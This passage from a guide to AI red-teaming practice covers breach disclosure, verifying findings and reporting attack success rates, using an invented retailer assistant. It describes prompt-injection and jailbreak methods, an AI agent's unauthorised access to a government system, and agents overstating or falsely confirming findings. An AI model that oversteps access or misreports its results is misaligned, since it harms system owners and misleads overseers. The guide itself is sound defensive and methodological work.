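Slow notification also happens outside AI companies. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of how the agency handled its own data breaches. Between mid-2018 and mid-2025, Services Australia reported 165 breaches to the privacy regulator, taking at least 50 days for 117 of them. Many of those breaches may have been minor, and the audit covered notices to a regulator rather than to a victim. Still, the agency OpenAI was dealing with had often been slower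 to report a problem than OpenAI was.

The released messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. Anyone who finds a problem in somebody else's system should agree with the owner on the timing of any public statement during the first calls, but shouldn't delay the warning to negotiate it.

In *How we will do better for Australia*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI apologized for the unauthorized access and for its response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee on October 6. Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business* lists immediate incident reporting among the changes Kwon promised.

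### Why people stay silent

OpenAI had a reason to hesitate, whether or not this influenced the company. Telling Australia about the vulnerability meant admitting that OpenAI's agent had used it. Albanese said the government would seek advice on whether anyone had committed an offense and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. A small testing firm in the same position might worry about losing its business.

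Testers protect themselves best by stopping early. A tester who follows a link into a log store and closes it again has much less to explain than one who downloads the contents. The retailer can also promise in the contract not to sue testers who stray outside the scope by accident, provided they stop and report it promptly. Such a promise is one form of safe harbor, which protects people who find and report flaws in good faith.

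A safe harbor protects testers only from whoever grants it. The retailer's promise doesn't bind its supplier, which could still complain to the police. In the United States, the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors since 2022 not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't prevent state charges or civil lawsuits, and it doesn't apply in other countries. Testers who work across borders need legal advice before the test, since there may be no time to get it afterward.

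Independent researchers have no client, so they are more exposed than hired testers to legal action and account suspension. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI companies should promise not to take either step over good-faith research. A suspended researcher can't continue the work or check a fix. To guard against people who pose as researchers in order to misuse a model, the proposal would have independent reviewers decide who gets access and hear appeals, which would protect known researchers better than unknown ones.

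If the contract bars testers from discussing anything they learn, they may also be unable to warn the supplier, even when the retailer does nothing. The contract should therefore say when testers can warn the supplier themselves. For example, it could let them share the technical details, without naming the retailer, if the retailer hasn't passed on the warning within two working days. Clients may dislike losing some control over the timing. The clause could let them choose the wording and contact the supplier first, but not delay the warning indefinitely.

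Sometimes a tester reports a problem and the vendor says it doesn't qualify. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but write the rules for conventional software. Google's bounty for its AI products, launched in October 2025, excludes jailbreaks and directs people to the in-product feedback tools. OpenAI's safety bounty would reject result A because the attack works too rarely.

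A company should hear about a dangerous flaw even if its bounty rules exclude it. The company still has to limit what it pays for, because thousands of reports of rude chatbots could keep it from noticing one about stolen money. If the bounty form rejects result A, the testers can send it to the vendor's ordinary security contact, describe the misdirected refund first, and leave "jailbreak" out of the subject line.

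*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that researchers report AI flaws on a standard form, and that developers accept a wider range of reports and protect the people who send them. It also proposes a coordination center that would pass each report to every company it concerns. This would be particularly useful for a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, because a tester who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed. A center that collected working attacks would attract attackers, so it would need strict limits on who could read the reports.

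### Which legal deadlines apply

Several laws now set deadlines for reporting incidents, but they mostly bind the companies that develop AI, make software or control personal data. The main ones, as of December 2026, are:

| Law | Who must report | What and when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, without undue delay |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organizations that control personal data | Most personal data breaches, to a regulator, within 72 hours of becoming aware |
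| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier AI models | Critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Large developers of frontier AI models | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
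| California and New York data breach laws | Businesses that own or license the affected data | Notice to affected residents within 30 days |

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Companies that sign it agree to make a first report within five days if their model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The AI Act has separate deadlines for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but the EU has postponed the main duties for those systems until at least December 2027.

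None of the AI laws in the table requires an outside tester to report a client's incident to a regulator, but a tester can still cause the client to miss a deadline. If testers discover a reportable incident and wait three weeks to include it in their report, the 15 days California allows will have passed before the developer reads about it. A regulator might count from the day the developer found out or from the day its contractor did, so the delay could leave the developer arguing over which date applies.

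Under the GDPR, a testing firm that processes personal data for a client must tell the client without undue delay if that data leaks. This would apply if the firm lost a laptop that held customer conversations from result D, which is another reason not to save them.

The AI laws might not have required OpenAI to warn Services Australia sooner. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires injury, death or a catastrophic risk, although it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Even when a report is due, it goes to the state's emergency services office, not to the organization whose system the model entered. The investigation had found no evidence that the agent read personal information, so data breach laws may not have applied either. Testers and developers therefore need their own rule about telling the victim.

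### Applying the procedure to result D

In the invented example, a tester is checking how the retailer's assistant records its conversations. An error message contains a link to the supplier's log store. The tester follows it, expecting a login page, and sees a list of real conversations with customers' names and order numbers. The tester closes the page and starts a log:

| October 14, 2026 | Action |
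|---|---|
| 10:20 | Opened the link and saw about ten conversations; closed the page |
| 10:24 | Saved the address and one screenshot with the names blanked out; told the other testers to stay away from the link |
| 10:31 | Called the retailer's named contact, who answered |
| 10:40 | Sent written confirmation; the contact acknowledged it |
| 10:55 | Agreed that the retailer would call the supplier and its own compliance officer |
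| 12:15 | The retailer reported that the supplier had closed public access |

The written confirmation needs only a few lines:

> At 10:20 today, one of our testers followed a link in an error message and reached a log store that appears to belong to your supplier. It opened without a password and showed real customer conversations. We viewed one page, kept one redacted screenshot and have not gone back. We don't know how long the store has been open or who else has seen it. Please ask the supplier to close public access and keep its access logs.

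It is easy to forget to request that the logs be kept when in a hurry. Without them, the supplier may not be able to tell whether anyone else read the conversations, and the retailer may have to assume that someone did.

The retailer calls the supplier because their contract lets it demand an answer. The retailer's compliance officer then works out which customers the data store exposed and where they live. If some are in the EU, the GDPR's 72-hour notification deadline may already be running. European regulators allow a short investigation to confirm a breach before they consider the organization aware of it, but there is little to confirm when the data store is open and names are visible. In California and New York, whether the law requires notice depends partly on what the conversations contain. The breach laws there cover specific kinds of data, such as card numbers with security codes,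 and might not cover a name and an order number.

If nobody had answered at 10:31, the tester would have called the deputy, and then the next contact listed in the rules of engagement. The tester should not go back to the store every hour to see whether it is still open. The supplier can confirm the repair, or give the testers written permission to check it.

In the final report, the problem should move from a footnote to its own short entry near the front, under a heading such as "Problems outside the scope." The entry should include the times from the log, who informed the supplier, what the supplier did and what is still unknown. It should also state that the testers did not examine the store, so that readers don't mistake a chance discovery for a test of the supplier's security.

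A reader can often spot bad escalation from the dates. If testers found exposed customer data on October 14 and the first mention of it is in a report dated November 6, somebody should ask what happened in between. The reader should also search the footnotes and appendices for "out of scope." If a serious problem appears there and the report doesn't name who was warned, it is safest to assume nobody was, and the reader should call the affected system's owner that day.

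## Checking that each reported vulnerability is real

Unless a problem is urgent, testers usually have time to check that it is real before they report it. A false positive is a finding that describes a vulnerability the system doesn't have. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) counts a finding as a false positive if it matches no known flaw and nobody can confirm it, either by carrying out the attack or by showing that something in the system changed.

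Suppose the retailer's testers have four more candidate findings, all invented for this example and all false:

| What went wrong | At the retailer | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A scanner counted a harmless answer as a success | The assistant refused in words the scanner didn't recognize | Read the answer |
| The model made up data that looks like a leak | The assistant listed a customer's name, address and order number | Ask the system owner whether that record exists |
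| The assistant described an action it never took | It claimed to have closed an account, but the account still works | Look for the tool call in the logs, then try the account |
| A language model drafted a finding from nothing | The draft describes a flaw in a password-reset tool that the assistant doesn't have | Have a second person repeat the attack from the written steps |

### Scanners that count refusals as successes

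An automated scanner can send thousands of attacks and sort the answers without anyone reading them. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that the results "include many false positives" and advises testers to treat them only as a list of candidates. Experts then need to try the promising attacks by hand to see whether they work and whether they are useful against the system under test.

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman et al., 2026) examines Garak, a popular open-source scanner in which 82 percent of the built-in judges are fixed rules. A rule might search for common refusal phrases and record a successful attack if it finds none, so it would count a refusal in unusual words as a successful attack.

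The researchers ran 25 kinds of attack on three models, then had a language model judge answers that another judge had already assessed. The two judges disagreed about more than 5 percent of the answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and about more than half in six. Using a model as the judge in the unreliable categories raised accuracy from 72 to 89 percent, measured against a separate model's verdicts. If those verdicts were right, this approach still misjudged about one answer in nine.

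Even a good judge can produce mostly false alarms when real successes are rare. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), one of the strongest methods had a false positive rate of 5.8 percent on a set of answers that included refusals. At that rate, a judge would flag about 17 of the 300 answers in result C, although none is harmful. A tester could read those answers in half an hour and keep them from being reported to the retailer as successful attacks.

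Testers also need to check the content of an answer, not just its tone, because a model may agree to explain a crime and then give instructions that don't work. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorts responses to jailbreaks into refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers, incorrect answers and real successes.

### Invented leaks and imaginary actions

A language model can make up a plausible name, address and card number. Before testers report a leak, they should ask the system owner to check whether the data matches a real record. The owner only has to answer yes or no, so the testers don't see any more personal information.

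When an assistant appears to reveal a customer's data, testers can compare its output with the database. A match on the name, order number and date together is strong evidence that the data is real, though a common surname alone proves little. Testers can also plant an invented customer with a unique code in the staging database. If the code later appears in another customer's conversation, the assistant almost certainly got it from the database.

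Real data isn't always a leak either. The assistant may have quoted an address that anyone can read on the retailer's help pages.

Records such as the payment ledger will reveal when a reported action never happened, but AI agents that carry out tests can also misread a system's reply. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, describe a false finding by ARTEMIS, an agent they built. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in to a system with a default password because the server replied "200 OK," the standard web code for a successful request. The login had failed, and the server had successfully sent back the login page, which a person using a browser would have noticed right away.

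### How often AI agents and human testers are wrong

Lin and colleagues had ten security professionals and several AI agents attack the same university network of about 8,000 machines. In their results, 2 of the professionals' 71 findings were invalid (3 percent), compared with 14 of the 41 findings from five agent setups (34 percent). Three other agents found nothing, two of them because they refused the task.

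Both versions of ARTEMIS had a component that checked whether each finding was relevant and reproducible, but the better version still got 2 of its 11 findings wrong and the other got 5 of 11 wrong. Someone still had to check the better version's findings, even though it came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, under a scoring system that rewarded severe and technically complex findings.

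The study was too small for firm statistical conclusions, and it used models from 2025. The researchers expect that agents that can operate a browser will avoid many of these mistakes.

### The curl project and its flood of false reports

Some false findings come from people who ask a chatbot to find a vulnerability and submit its answer without checking it. The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, have published detailed figures on this problem. Their percentages may not apply to AI security assessments, because the reports concern ordinary software and come mostly from outsiders rather than hired testers. But the basic task of deciding which findings are real is the same.

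| Period | Share of reports that described a real vulnerability |
|---|---|
| 2024 | About 15 percent |
| First half of 2025 | About 5 percent |
| April 2026 | 15 to 16 percent |
| November 2026 (one batch of 45 from an Anthropic scanner) | 11 percent |

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20 percent of the vulnerability reports submitted to curl that year were "AI slop," or worthless text from an AI tool. One of his 21 examples was a report, marked critical, that the code changes for a known vulnerability were on the internet. Curl is open source, so all its code is published there.

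Since 2019, curl's bug bounty had paid more than $90,000 for 81 real vulnerabilities, and Stenberg had considered it a success. But each report took up the time of three or four people on the seven-person security team, some of whom had only about three hours a week for curl. Stenberg thought charging a fee to submit a report would be hostile in an open project. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowered the reputation of people who sent bad ones, but they could open new accounts.

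In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg announced that the program would stop on January 31, 2026, to try to reduce what he called "terror reporting." Ending the rewards would at least reduce the temptation to submit random AI output, although he doubted it would stop people who believed they were helping.

Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of December 13, 2025 that two of that week's six reports were clearly slop, but that AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities the project was preparing to publish.

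By April 2026, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and nearly all involved AI, but the share that described real vulnerabilities had recovered. Removing the reward may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend (*High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). Better AI tools are probably a large part of the reason.

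Made-up reports have almost disappeared since that spring. By late 2026, the curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, as many as the bounty had produced in its first six years.

### What Mythos found in curl

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Mythos, because it was so good at finding security flaws. Someone with access used it to examine curl's code and sent Stenberg the results on May 6. They included five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities."

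*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes five vulnerabilities that an AI reported as "confirmed." The curl security team spent several hours reviewing them and accepted one, with low severity. Three of the others were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg was amused by the word "confirmed" because the AI had confirmed the findings itself.

Mythos checked every candidate vulnerability against the source code, but this did not catch the three false positives, which described limitations that curl's documentation already explained to programmers. Catching them required reading the documentation or asking curl's developers. The Japan AI Safety Institute includes a similar check in step 11 of its guide, where testers confirm the preconditions for a vulnerability with the departments responsible for the system.

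One in five is a poor result, but Mythos also described about twenty ordinary bugs with hardly any false positives. Curl was also a difficult target, because other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in it over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg dismissed the excitement about Mythos as mostly marketing but still considered AI tools much better than older code analyzers at finding flaws.

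*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* describes similar errors in a test of leading models on individual pieces of code. False positive rates ranged from 15 to 46 percent, and many of the reported problems were intended behavior or purely theoretical. The paper attributes the errors to training data with too many examples of vulnerable code, which makes models label code unsafe too often. It concludes that the models are unusable for real security work, but the curl project's experience suggests that they can be useful if people check the results.

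### Real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities

In November 2026, an Anthropic service called OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the team judged 5 to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, 3 not to be bugs and 1 to be completely wrong. The last one had the problem backward, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

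Of the 45 findings, 41 identified something worth fixing, but only 5 were the vulnerabilities they were reported to be. Some of the difference is because the maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. In September, the same scanner had helped an Anthropic researcher find a much more serious flaw, which could let a malicious server run code on a user's computer. The curl team confirmed it within hours.

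Testers of AI systems also have to decide what counts as a vulnerability. If the retailer's assistant reveals its system prompt, the behavior is real, but the prompt may contain nothing that an attacker could use. In that case, testers should say so and report the behavior as a minor observation. They shouldn't leave it out, because the Japan AI Safety Institute warns that attackers can use details of a system's inner workings to prepare other attacks.

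AI-drafted reports are also too long. Stenberg complains that they run to hundreds of lines and often repeat points, and he says a short first paragraph in which a person explains the problem would improve them. Testers who draft findings with AI should write that paragraph themselves, because a tester who can't explain the problem in a few sentences probably doesn't understand it well enough to report it. They should also check every number and quotation against the logs.

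### Comparing the cost of checking with the cost of a mistake

In 2025, three or four people spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report to curl, so a false report could waste 1.5 to 12 hours of work.

For a rough comparison, suppose an assessment has 20 findings and a second tester spends an hour checking each one. At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for a professional tester, the checks would cost $1,200. If AI agents produced the findings and were wrong as often as those in the study, about seven would be false, and the system owner would waste between 10 and 84 hours on them. If people produced the findings, probably at most one would be false, and the owner would waste no more than 12 hours.

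Counting only working time, a full check is usually worthwhile for findings from AI agents but may not be for findings from experienced people. Both estimates are uncertain because they combine a small study with one project's figures. They also leave out the most expensive mistakes, such as a retailer turning off refunds because of a reported attack that isn't real.

A reasonable compromise is to look up every claimed leak and action, which takes minutes, and to have a second person reproduce every severe finding and every finding from an AI agent. A second AI model can help sort the candidates, but ARTEMIS and Mythos both still produced false findings after automatic checks.

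The second person should work from the written record and make enough attempts to have a good chance of reproducing the result. For result A, 20 attempts would have about a 96 percent chance of at least one success. If all 20 fail, the six ledger entries still show that the attack worked earlier, and the testers should look for something that has changed. If a finding can't be reproduced and has no such evidence, the testers can report it as "unconfirmed," with the number of attempts. If customers could be losing money or data in the meantime, the testers should call the owner before they finish checking.

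Checking takes time even when the reports are good. According to Stenberg (2026), curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026 so they could rest. In October, they began handling minor vulnerabilities in public, partly so more people could help assess them.

### How a reader can spot unchecked findings

Testers who call a finding "confirmed" should explain who confirmed it and how. Readers should be suspicious if the only evidence for a leak or an action is text that a model wrote. They should also look for how many candidates the testers' tools flagged and how many the testers rejected. If a scanner flagged 60 attacks and all 60 appear in the report as vulnerabilities, probably nobody checked them.

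## Stating attack success rates and comparisons correctly

Once the retailer's testers have confirmed that six refunds were misdirected, they can report result A as 6 successes in 40 attempts, an attack success rate of 15 percent. That rate depends on the testers' choices as well as on the assistant, though readers tend to treat it as a property of the assistant alone.

Testers choose which attempts to count. If they tried a dozen files, kept the one that worked best and ran it 40 times, a 15 percent success rate describes their best file rather than a typical one. They also choose how many tries make up one attempt. If they gave each test customer ten tries and counted a success when any of them worked, the same assistant would have a much higher rate. The temperature, system prompt, upload filter and judge can also change the result.

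### How precise is 6 out of 40?

Forty attempts are a small sample. If the testers ran another 40, they might see three misdirected refunds or ten, even if nothing had changed. A confidence interval shows which underlying rates fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. Its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For result A, the interval runs from about 7 to 29 percent. The "95 percent" describes the method: if testers repeated the whole test many times, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true rate.

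The simpler formula taught in most introductory statistics courses, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 4 to 26 percent here. It breaks down when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, because the interval has zero width.

More attempts narrow the interval slowly. At a rate of 15 percent, the testers would need about 200 attempts to narrow it to five points either way. For result A that would probably be a waste of time, since an executive should be just as unwilling to leave refunds running with an attack success rate of 7 percent as with one of 29 percent.

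Precision matters more when comparing two systems. Suppose the retailer is considering a rival assistant (also invented), and the same file misdirects 10 refunds in 40 attempts. The rival looks 10 percentage points worse, but the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 8 points better to 27 points worse. The retailer shouldn't choose between the two on that evidence.

A confidence interval covers only sampling error. It does not widen when the judge mislabels results or the staging system differs from the live one.

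### Ten tries instead of one

If an attacker uploads the file ten times and the tries are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about 20 percent (0.85^10). The chance of at least one misdirected refund therefore rises from about 56 percent with five tries to about 80 percent with ten. The 80 percent figure is uncertain because the success rate per try is uncertain. If that rate is 7 percent, the chance over ten tries is about 52 percent, and if it is 29 percent, the chance is about 97 percent.

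Independence means that the outcome of one attempt doesn't affect the chances of the next. The retailer's testers made this plausible by resetting the test customer before each attempt. *HAVE* (2026) describes the same precaution for attacks on ordinary software. Its system restores a saved copy of the machine before every attempt, because a failed attack can leave a program in an unpredictable state. The system then calculates a Wilson interval from the results.

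A real attacker can't reset the system between tries. The fraud team might block the account after the second try, which would bring the attacker's chances well below 80 percent. But an attacker who studies the failures and rewrites the file might do better than 80 percent.

The calculation is also wrong when 15 percent is an average over cases with different success rates. Suppose a test used many kinds of order, and the file always worked on gift-card orders and never on others. If 15 percent of the orders were paid by gift card, the overall success rate would be 15 percent, and the chance of at least one success in ten tries on a single randomly chosen order would still be only 15 percent.

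In response to draft US government guidance, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that an AI agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails different tasks each time, and that an overall score can't distinguish the two. The researchers ran each task five times and want evaluators to report how much each task's outcome varied across runs.

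The retailer's testers can report the 80 percent figure if they label it as a calculation. They could also check it by running several sequences of ten tries without resets.

### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2025) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. The paper treats a rate as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack achieves a certain kind of goal under certain conditions. Two rates are comparable if those probabilities are worth comparing, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and if the rates measure them accurately, which it calls measurement validity.

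They explain the first condition with a medical trial. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would prove little, however many patients took part. People who test AI make a similar mistake when they compare two attacks but give one more tries than the other.

In one study, an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89 percent of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B, an older open-weight model from Meta, while an established attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), succeeded on 31 percent. GCG, which adds a computed string of characters to the request, got one response per request. But Generation Exploitation sampled 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. Even if each try has only a 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 392 tries will succeed about 98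 percent of the time.

To find out how much repetition mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues took the 100 requests from the original study and sampled 49 responses to each under each of the 49 settings, using two sizes of Llama 2. The success rate for single responses stayed around 20 percent under nearly all the settings, except at the highest temperatures. But when they counted a request as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the rate rose as the settings made word choice more random.

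At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a single try, but more requests went from almost no chance to a small one. Over 49 tries, a 3 percent chance per try becomes a 78 percent chance of at least one success. The original study concluded that some settings made the model more vulnerable, but most of the effect came from combining those settings with many tries.

A second study gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries but sent each plain request only once as a baseline. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline success rate was 31 percent, while the best jailbreak reached 88 percent and many of the others less than 60. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83 percent of them succeeded at least once. The two teams used different judges, so this comparison is only rough, but it suggests that an attacker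 could have done better by repeating the plain request than by using most of the jailbreak methods.

Some of those 160 "harmful" requests weren't harmful, which is a failure of measurement validity. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. The study had reported success rates above 80 percent for political requests to two of OpenAI's models, even though the company bans political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten political requests clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

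Their argument doesn't apply to tests meant only to show that a weakness exists. Six misdirected refunds prove that the attack can work, whatever its true success rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that the argument is only qualitative, and tries to calculate how much evidence a result provides when successes are rare.

In the retailer's report, the ratio between the success rates of the hidden instruction (15 percent) and the jailbreak in result B (30 of 40, or 75 percent) is meaningless, because the first attack loses money and the second makes the assistant rude. These rates therefore don't support a claim that the assistant is "five times more vulnerable to jailbreaks."

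### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

A judge can miss real successes and can count failures as successes. If the true rate is r, the rate the judge reports will on average be

(share of successes it catches × r) + (share of failures it miscounts × (1 − r))

Knowing a judge's overall accuracy is not enough to compare attack success rates. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on each of two systems succeed half the time, and the judge classifies about 80 percent of the answers from each system correctly. But the measured success rates are 46 percent for one system and 60 percent for the other, because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them.

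Judge errors distort attack success rates most when real successes are rare. According to *Agentic Security* (2026), the pattern-matching judges that come with most red-teaming tools catch about 90 percent of real successes but also flag about 30 percent of harmless answers. If 5 percent of attacks really succeed, such a judge will report a success rate of about 33 percent, and only about one in seven of its reported successes will be real.

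Testers who know both of the judge's error rates can estimate the true success rate by subtracting the false alarm rate from the reported rate, then dividing by the judge's detection rate minus its false alarm rate. Here, that is (33 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30), or 5 percent. They need error rates measured on the system under test, because the same judge may do worse on another model's style of answer.

Changing the judge can reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a paper in which the attack success rate was 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 percent for Haiku and 36 percent for Sonnet.

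### Eight judges, the same answers

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, studied how researchers choose their judges and how much the choice matters. They reviewed 76 papers on red teaming language models, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Twenty-three papers gave no definition of harm, and only five developed their own. Another 23 borrowed a definition from earlier work, and 18 left the matter to whichever model did the judging. (Some papers did more than one of these.)

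The researchers then used different judges to score the same answers. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and used two attacks on two small open-weight models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The attacks were GCG and refusal-direction ablation, which alters a model's internal workings to suppress refusals. Eight judges scored all 2,080 answers. A person also labeled the 1,040 answers from GCG and judged 48 of them to be real successes.

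The table gives the results for GCG. Four of the judges are the same model, GPT-4o, with different instructions.

| Judge | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Successes missed | False alarms | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | | |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
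| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 0 to 10, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The formula is

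(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human labels on 92 percent of the answers, but its kappa was only 0.21. Nearly all the answers were failures, so a judge that flagged the same number of answers at random would have agreed about 90 percent of the time. A judge that labeled every answer a failure would have agreed with the human labels 95 percent of the time, with a kappa of zero.

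Two automated judges gave opposite answers about which model was weaker. The HarmBench classifier put Llama 2's attack success rate at more than twice Llama 3's, and OpenAI Moderation did the reverse, while the human labels showed little difference. Only OpenAI Moderation's gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it came largely from mistakes. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the human labeler had not counted as successes, and 32 of them appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 answers that the labeler had counted as successes, mostly fake news and fake reviews.

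Judges also disagreed because they defined harm differently. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as an obvious joke. A judge that counts any compliance as a success will count more successes than one that counts only answers that could hurt somebody. The test in the human guidelines depended on the request. Steps for hacking or making weapons counted even if they wouldn't work, but fake news had to be plausible enough to do harm.

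The attack success rate also depends on the cutoff score. It was 4.6 percent when the researchers counted scores of 3 or more on the five-point scale as successes, but 1.3 percent when they counted only scores of 5, as some published studies do.

Some conclusions were the same under all eight judges. For example, refusal-direction ablation always had a higher success rate than GCG, by 58 to 91 percentage points. A mediocre judge may be good enough to detect a gap that large, but it can't establish a difference of two or three points.

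The study's human labels came from one person, the paper's first author, who also wrote the guidelines and couldn't check every factual claim in the answers. Wan and colleagues therefore treat the labels as a reference point, not as the truth. They used only two old models and English requests from a single collection. Their four sets of instructions for GPT-4o differed in several ways, so the higher kappa for the last judge doesn't prove that adding criteria helps. Their review covers papers from major conferences that describe their work as red teaming, and it leaves out most industry reports. The main result, that the judges gave different rates for identical answers, doesn't depend on the human labels.

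Wan and colleagues recommend that testers state what they count as harm, check the judge against a small hand-labeled sample, and report the judge's instructions, version and cutoff. For comparisons, they suggest using more than one judge, which also shows testers which answers to review by hand. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, rejecting 918 and accepting 10, so a person would have had to read only the other 112 to settle every dispute.

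For result B, the retailer's testers could define rudeness in writing and have two people label the 40 replies separately. If the two often disagree, the testers need to revise the definition before reporting a rate.

### What NIST asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two documents in early 2026 on reporting AI test results. Both are about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, but much of their advice also applies to attack success rates.

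AI 800-2 is a voluntary guide to running automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on January 30, with comments due by March 31. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft recommends that evaluators analyze results statistically, state the uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims. It suggests reporting results for individual test items as well as totals. It also warns that a statistical analysis may not account for changes in prompt formatting.

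NIST's guide, AI 800-2, still appears to be a draft. NIST's list of announcements showed no final version in early December 2026, although the list may be incomplete. Testers who cite the guide should call it a draft and shouldn't present it as a standard for red teaming. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, isn't a standard for red teaming either, since it explicitly excludes the practice.

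NIST's *New Report* explains how AI 800-3, the report on statistical methods that NIST published in February, distinguishes between how well a model does on a particular set of questions and how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The second estimate is less certain because it also depends on which questions the evaluators chose. NIST analyzed results from 22 models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs of models differed reliably on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

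The same distinction applies to result A. The testers used one file 40 times, so the interval of 7 to 29 percent is only for that file's success rate. A hidden instruction with different wording might work every time or never.

To learn about hidden instructions in general, the testers would need many different files. Suppose they tried ten files 40 times each, and one file always worked while the other nine never did. A careless calculation from 40 successes in 400 attempts would give an interval of 7 to 13 percent. But the testers have a sample of only ten files, so the interval for the share of such files that work is 2 to 40 percent. NIST recommends considering a statistical model that separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. Such a model can give more precise estimates, but only if its extra assumptions hold.

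### Two published results: "100 percent" and "never"

In January 2025, Cisco announced a 100 percent attack success rate against DeepSeek R1, a new Chinese model, and news outlets around the world repeated the figure. Cisco and researchers from the University of Pennsylvania had tested an automated attack on 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the attack succeeded on all 50.

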